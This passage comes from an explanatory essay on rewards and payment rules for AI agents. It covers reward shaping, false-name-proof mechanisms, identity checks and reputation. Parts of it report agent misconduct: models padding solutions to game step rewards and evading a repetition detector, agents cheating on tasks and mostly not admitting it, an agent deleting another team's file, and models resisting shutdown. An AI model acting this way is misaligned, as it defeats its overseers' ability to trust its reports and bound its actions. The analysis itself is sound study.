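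Checking answers doesn't stop padding either, because a repetitive solution can still end with the right answer. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition detector missed.

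Two later surveys, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still list both unnecessary steps and too few steps as known results of training on such scores. Jia and colleagues train the scoring model itself using the idea that a solution is only as good as its worst step. They tested how well the model finds errors and chooses between finished answers, which is easier than scoring an agent that is learning to raise its score.

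### Rewards that cancel along the way

Reinforcement learning has an older method for giving feedback during a task without rewarding detours. The developer chooses a function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives every state of the task a fixed value. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Potential-based shaping* uses a discount factor γ, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later.

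Suppose an agent is repairing a program that passes three of its ten tests. A simple bonus of 1 for each repaired test can be earned repeatedly, by breaking a test and repairing it again. To prevent this, let Φ be the number of tests that pass, and let γ be 1. Repairing a test now earns 1 and breaking one costs 1:

| Tests passing | Extra rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 | 2 |

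The agent earns nothing from the detour because the intermediate values cancel, as they do under the per-step rule for contests. The formula includes the discount factor γ so that the values also cancel when γ is below 1.

When the task ends, the potential has to return to zero. In the example, the agent loses 5 at the end, so the extra rewards total −3 on every route and can't affect which route is best. They only let the agent learn earlier whether it is making progress. If the agent could keep the 5, it would have a permanent reason to make tests pass, even by deleting the code they check.

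Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding rewards derived from a potential never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal in some task, unless the developer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of extra rewards to bonuses that did not come from a potential.

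The guarantee holds only if the agent receives the negative rewards too. If the developer replaced them with zero, the agent would earn 1 every time it broke and repaired a test. A state must also have the same value when the agent leaves it as when it arrived, which may not hold if a model estimates the value afresh each time. The theorem describes the best possible behaviour, which an agent may not have learned by the time training stops. Shaping also doesn't fix a bad outcome reward, so an agent that could get full marks by faking the final result still can.

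Shaping also can't directly replace Moonshot's bonuses. If Φ counted the sub-agents at work, the orchestrator would gain reward when a sub-agent started and lose the same amount when it finished. The net shaping reward would be zero for both idle and useful sub-agents, so an orchestrator that had settled into working alone might continue to do so. Moonshot's bonuses reward delegation itself, which is why they have to be removed later. Shaping works better when the developer can measure progress on the job, such as the share of required files that have passed a check. Splitting a subtask then leaves the total shaping reward unchanged.

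### How often current agents cheat

Agents still exploit flaws in how people score their work, though some do so much less than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

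A low cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked.

Neither test specifically measures splitting. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan looks for agents that tamper with the scoring, reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using. An agent that starts ten needless sub-agents may do none of these things, so a model with a low cheating rate could still have learned to pad its work.

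## Making extra identities costly or traceable

Unlike a developer training its own agents, a buyer in an open market usually can't tell which agents have the same owner. If no acceptable payment rule resists false names by itself, the designer can make extra names more expensive or find out who owns them.

### How much a name has to cost

An operator profits from using k accounts only if the extra payment it gains exceeds the cost of the k − 1 extra accounts. Suppose a $1,000 job needs two members and the buyer pays each account its Shapley value. An operator that splits its half of the work across k accounts, all of them necessary for the job, gets k/(k + 1) of the money. The table assumes that each extra account costs $60.

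| Names | Operator's pay | Manipulation gain | Cost of extra names | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $667 | $167 | $60 | $107 |
| 3 | $750 | $250 | $120 | $130 |
| 4 | $800 | $300 | $180 | $120 |

The operator stops at three names, which still cuts the other member's pay from $500 to $250. A name has to cost at least $167, a sixth of the job's price, to prevent the split altogether.

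The fee for extra accounts should be high enough that no number of them is profitable. In the earlier Banzhaf example with three parts, using two accounts gained the operator nothing, but using three gained $225, so each of the two extra accounts would have to cost at least $112.50. To set the fee, the designer should divide the gain from using k accounts by k − 1 for every possible k and charge the largest result.

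A registration fee is also weaker if the operator can reuse the account. A $60 account used for ten of these $1,000 jobs costs only $6 per job, and the operator's best choice is then 12 names, which leaves the other member with $77. Charging for every job avoids this, but honest participants also have to pay each time.

### Voting when extra votes cost money

If names cost nothing, a false-name-proof vote between two options can do little better than toss a coin whenever the voters disagree. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found that even a small cost changes this. In their model, the first vote is free and each further vote costs a fraction c of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options get votes, their rule gives the leading option a chance of winning equal to

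1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by three votes to two wins with probability 65%, and a lead of four votes makes it certain to win. An extra vote never raises the chance of winning by more than 0.15, so it is never worth more than it costs. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other false-name-proof rule follows the majority more closely, provided that the rule treats both options alike and never gives anyone a reason not to vote.

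The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is below 1/(2c). Such close results become rare in large elections, so the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) extended the analysis to arbitrary costs in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*.

The designer has to set c for the voter with the most at stake. If an extra account costs $150, c is 0.15 for someone who would gain $1,000 by winning but only 0.0015 for someone who would gain $100,000. To deter the second person, the designer can't make any lead below 334 votes decisive.

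The rule also fails when voters share the cost. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied two to two. If both supporters of one option buy an extra vote, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that prevents this too, but it is much less accurate. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, this second rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large elections.

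### Fees and deposits

A registration fee is simple, but the platform can't tell which account is someone's first, so honest participants pay it too, and the fee excludes people who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that a fee can be too high for poor participants and still too low to deter rich ones. In their example, a dollar matters 100 times as much to a poor participant as to a wealthy one, so it would take a $500 fee to deter the wealthy as much as a $5 fee deters the poor.

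An operator can avoid the fee by renting an account from someone who has already paid it. The rent may be much lower than the fee, since the owner can rent the account out again. If the platform returns the fees in equal shares to all accounts, it refunds the false accounts too.

A deposit costs honest participants less, because they get it back and lose only the use of the money in the meantime, but it still excludes people who don't have enough to deposit. Somebody also has to detect misconduct and decide when to keep the deposit. If the platform catches one false name in ten, it needs a deposit of about $1,670 to create an expected cost of $167. If it never catches any, that deposit costs the operator about $8 a month at 6% annual interest. An operator can also pay other people to open accounts and put down deposits, though they will probably charge more if they might lose the deposit.

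A fee on each submission, like the one that offsets lucky scores in contests, has to cover a different gain than a fee on each identity, so a fee that is high enough for one purpose may be too low for the other.

### Proof that an account belongs to a distinct person

A platform can limit each person to one identity instead of charging for new ones. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) describes several systems that try to do this without a central authority. BrightID relies on members to vouch for each other. Proof of Humanity collects videos and sends disputes to arbitrators. Idena gives everyone puzzles at the same time, which meets one of Douceur's conditions for telling participants apart. Other systems hold simultaneous in-person gatherings, since nobody can attend two at once.

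These checks take time, reduce participants' privacy, and exclude people who lack the necessary documents or contacts. An AI agent can't prove that it is a distinct person, so it has to rely on its owner's proof. This helps the buyer, because agents that share one person's proof count together. But a company with 50 willing employees can still supply 50 valid proofs.

A platform can limit each person to one identity without learning who they are. Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that a person can get only once per market. The person creates a new digital key, disguises it mathematically, and sends it to an intermediary with proof of their real identity. The intermediary checks that the person hasn't already requested a signature for that market, then signs the disguised key. The signature remains valid after the person removes the disguise. Other participants can see that the intermediary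 approved the key, but even the intermediary doesn't know whose it is. It could still guess by comparing when someone made a request with when a new key appears, so people should wait before using their keys.

These measures do not stop people from lending their accounts. Porobov mentions that some operators on Idena, known as puppeteers, paid to use the accounts of people who had passed the test. Each account belonged to a different real person. Conitzer and Yokoo classify such arrangements as collusion rather than false-name manipulation.

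A platform can reduce the burden of verifying identities by checking only some accounts, as Conitzer (2007) proposed in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that the platform looks for every group of accounts that would be a profitable manipulation if one operator owned them all, and asks at least two accounts in each group for identification. It removes any account that doesn't respond and repeats the process with the rest. In a majority vote that A wins by 60 to 40, the platform needs to check only 41 of A's voters.

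Under Shapley credit, the saving disappears when a job has three necessary accounts. Any two of them could belong to one operator who profits from the split, so the buyer has to check all three. With only two accounts, the buyer doesn't have to check either one, because an operator who owned both would get the full payment under one name anyway.

### Credentials that lead to an owner

A credential can also connect an agent to the company or person responsible for it. GLEIF, a foundation that promotes a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, proposes such credentials in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). An agent could use them to prove which organisation it represents and what that organisation allows it to do.

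The organisation bears the cost of registering and of issuing and cancelling credentials. GLEIF warns that requiring an outside party to approve every credential could be difficult for agents, which may work in groups and exist only briefly.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, called an A-corp, that would avoid most of those approvals. AI agents would run it and identifiable humans would own it. The agent in charge would hold a master key and use it to issue limited permissions to sub-agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Every action would carry a signature that investigators could trace to the A-corp and its owners. A buyer could then add up the work of all an owner's agents before calculating their pay.

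One person could own several A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, and note that large companies don't create a separate subsidiary for every customer. That is a good reason not to expect millions of A-corps, but many manipulations need only two or three. A payment rule should therefore count human owners rather than companies. An operator could still pay someone else to register as an owner, and requiring owners to be identified would exclude contributors who need to remain anonymous.

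A lasting identifier is not enough unless it leads to an owner. Gatta and colleagues make this point about ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The standard gives each agent a permanent identifier and a public record of feedback, but doesn't establish who is economically responsible for the agent.

### Detection from behaviour

A platform can look for accounts that seem to have the same owner, and Conitzer and Yokoo describe a way to do this using social networks. Suppose an operator creates twenty false accounts and connects them to each other and to its real account. Strangers are unlikely to accept connections from the false accounts, so every path from them to the rest of the network is likely to go through the real account. The platform starts with some accounts it knows are genuine and rejects any account that would lose its connection to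 them if one other account disappeared. If up to three people might conspire, the platform must also reject any account that would lose its connection if three others disappeared.

The platform may also reject honest people who have few connections. An operator can avoid rejection by buying old accounts that already have genuine connections.

Similar behaviour is weaker evidence that two accounts share an owner when AI agents run them than when people do. Two unrelated customers of the same AI company may run agents that write and act alike, while one operator can run several different models. Wrongly linking unrelated agents can also increase the gain from copying, as in Burnat and Davidson's simulations.

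### Measuring the price of a fake identity

Designers need to know how much a false identity costs in practice. Companies that check identities usually keep their estimates private, so Porobov proposes an open test. A platform offers money to any account that passes its identity check and then permanently gives up the verified identity. The platform starts with a low offer and raises it until many accounts suddenly accept. Porobov calls that offer the *price of forgery*.

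The result depends on the total amount available. Suppose an attacker has to spend $5,000 to find a way around the check and then $2 for each false account:

| Total available | Lowest offer at which the attacker breaks even |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | None |
| $10,000 | $4.00 |
| $100,000 | $2.11 |

A small test can make a weak check look secure. Porobov suggests gradually raising both the offer and the total. A designer should probably keep raising the total until it matches what an attacker could gain from the actual payment rule.

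The test also measures the price at which real people would sell their identities. That price may be much higher than the cost of renting an account for one contest, because the owner gets a rented account back.

Porobov argues that it can be cheaper to reduce what a false account can earn than to strengthen the identity check. The comparison should cover everything the account could earn before the platform closes it, not just one payment.

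### Why reputation is a weak substitute

Judging accounts only by their past behaviour, without considering who owns them, works poorly when an operator can abandon a bad record and start again under a new name.

Friedman and Resnick studied the problem in a game with randomly matched partners. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. When names are permanent, participants can keep each other honest by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer if new names are free.

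In Friedman and Resnick's solution, established participants sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept this until they have a good record. A participant who cheats and then starts again under a new identity therefore loses more than the cheating gained. But honest newcomers are cheated too, and each such encounter produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction α of participants leaves after each round, the average payoff is at most about

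1 − α/(2 − α).

The loss is about 5% of what full cooperation would produce if participants stay for ten rounds on average, and about 14% if they stay for four. Relying on reputation therefore causes especially large losses for agents that exist only briefly, unless they can use their owner's record.

False names can also raise a reputation directly. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a reputation measure can't be Sybil-proof if it treats all names alike and doesn't give everyone the same score. An operator can use false accounts to copy the entire network of ratings. Because the measure treats all names alike, the false counterpart of the most trusted participant gets the same score as the real one. A platform can avoid this by starting from accounts it already trusts, but it then has to choose those accounts.

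A good reputation can make cheating more tempting. Gatta and colleagues analyse an agent that earns a fee on the money customers entrust to it, but can instead steal part of that money and start again. A better reputation brings in more customers, which raises both the agent's future fees and the amount it can steal.

Suppose an agent earns a fee of 6% of the money entrusted to it each period, and values income one period later at 90% of income now. If its business stays the same size forever, the fees are worth 6%/(1 − 0.9) = 60% of one period's money. If the agent can steal 70% of that money, growth in its business makes stealing more attractive. If it instead values the next period's income at 95%, the fees are worth 120%, and growth makes honesty more attractive. This simple comparison applies when reputations change very slowly.

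Deposits can restore the incentive to be honest. If the agent must deposit 30% of the money it handles and loses the deposit when it steals, its gain from stealing falls from 70% to 40%. But if tying up the deposit costs 5% of its value per period, an honest agent gives up 1.5% of the money it handles, or a quarter of its fee. Its future fees are then worth 45% of the money it handles, only slightly more than the 40% it would gain by stealing.

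This model covers agents that replace one name with another, but not operators who run several names at once and may never need to abandon any of them.

### What counts as one agent

Even with complete information about the software, it may be unclear how many agents there are. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user's AI assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and consults models from other companies. The copies share an underlying model, but each has its own task and memory. Some of the other agents disappear as soon as they finish.

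Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identity, which connects an agent's actions to a responsible human, from *thick* identity, which separates agents according to their goals. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. But if each twin is equally happy when either succeeds, the law has to treat them as one, because otherwise one can take the blame while the other keeps the profit.

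For payment rules, thin identity is usually enough, because what matters is who keeps the money. Two agents belong to the same operator if they earn money for the same owner, and to different operators if they don't, whether or not they are copies of the same model. Shared memory doesn't change this, although it may help agents coordinate.

The exception is a group of agents that have different owners but share a goal of their own. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which some AI models resisted being shut down more often when told that the computer held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models care about what happens to their copies. The evidence is weak, since the models were also told that they would never run again. But if copies did favour each other, counting owners would not detect it.

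Gurney and Morstatter (2026) show in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that the number of participants in a market can depend entirely on its rules. They simulated a market with 16 providers, an exact copy of each provider's planning skill, and eight customers with 64 tasks. The market had 40 participants when each copy became a new supplier, but 24 when the original providers licensed out the copies as extra capacity, even though the computations were the same. If the customers had split a bonus equally among suppliers, copying an agent would have earned its owner a second share only in the first case. A buyer therefore has to specify whether copies count as separate suppliers, because this can't be worked out from technical logs.

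### What identification leaves unsolved

Knowing which operator owns each identity helps when the buyer can combine that operator's jobs. A buyer that pays a minimum of $20 per job can treat eight small jobs from one operator as one job and pay the minimum once. But knowing the owner doesn't stop an operator from reporting one bug as two, padding its work or flooding a shared computer with small jobs under its own name.

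Separate owners can also agree to do what one operator would do with false names. In the $1,000 job, the operator could ask a friend to do part of its work. The three accounts would then belong to three real people, and each would earn $333. The operator and the friend would get $667 between them instead of $500, so both would gain if the friend kept enough to more than cover any costs but less than $167. Under a perfect identity check, the operator would therefore have to pay for a real person's help instead of a false account. That may cost more, since the operator has to trust the friend not to keep the whole $333.

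If a rule rewards merging instead of splitting, two operators can agree to form a company and submit their work together. The company's credentials would be accurate, so the buyer would have no false name to detect.
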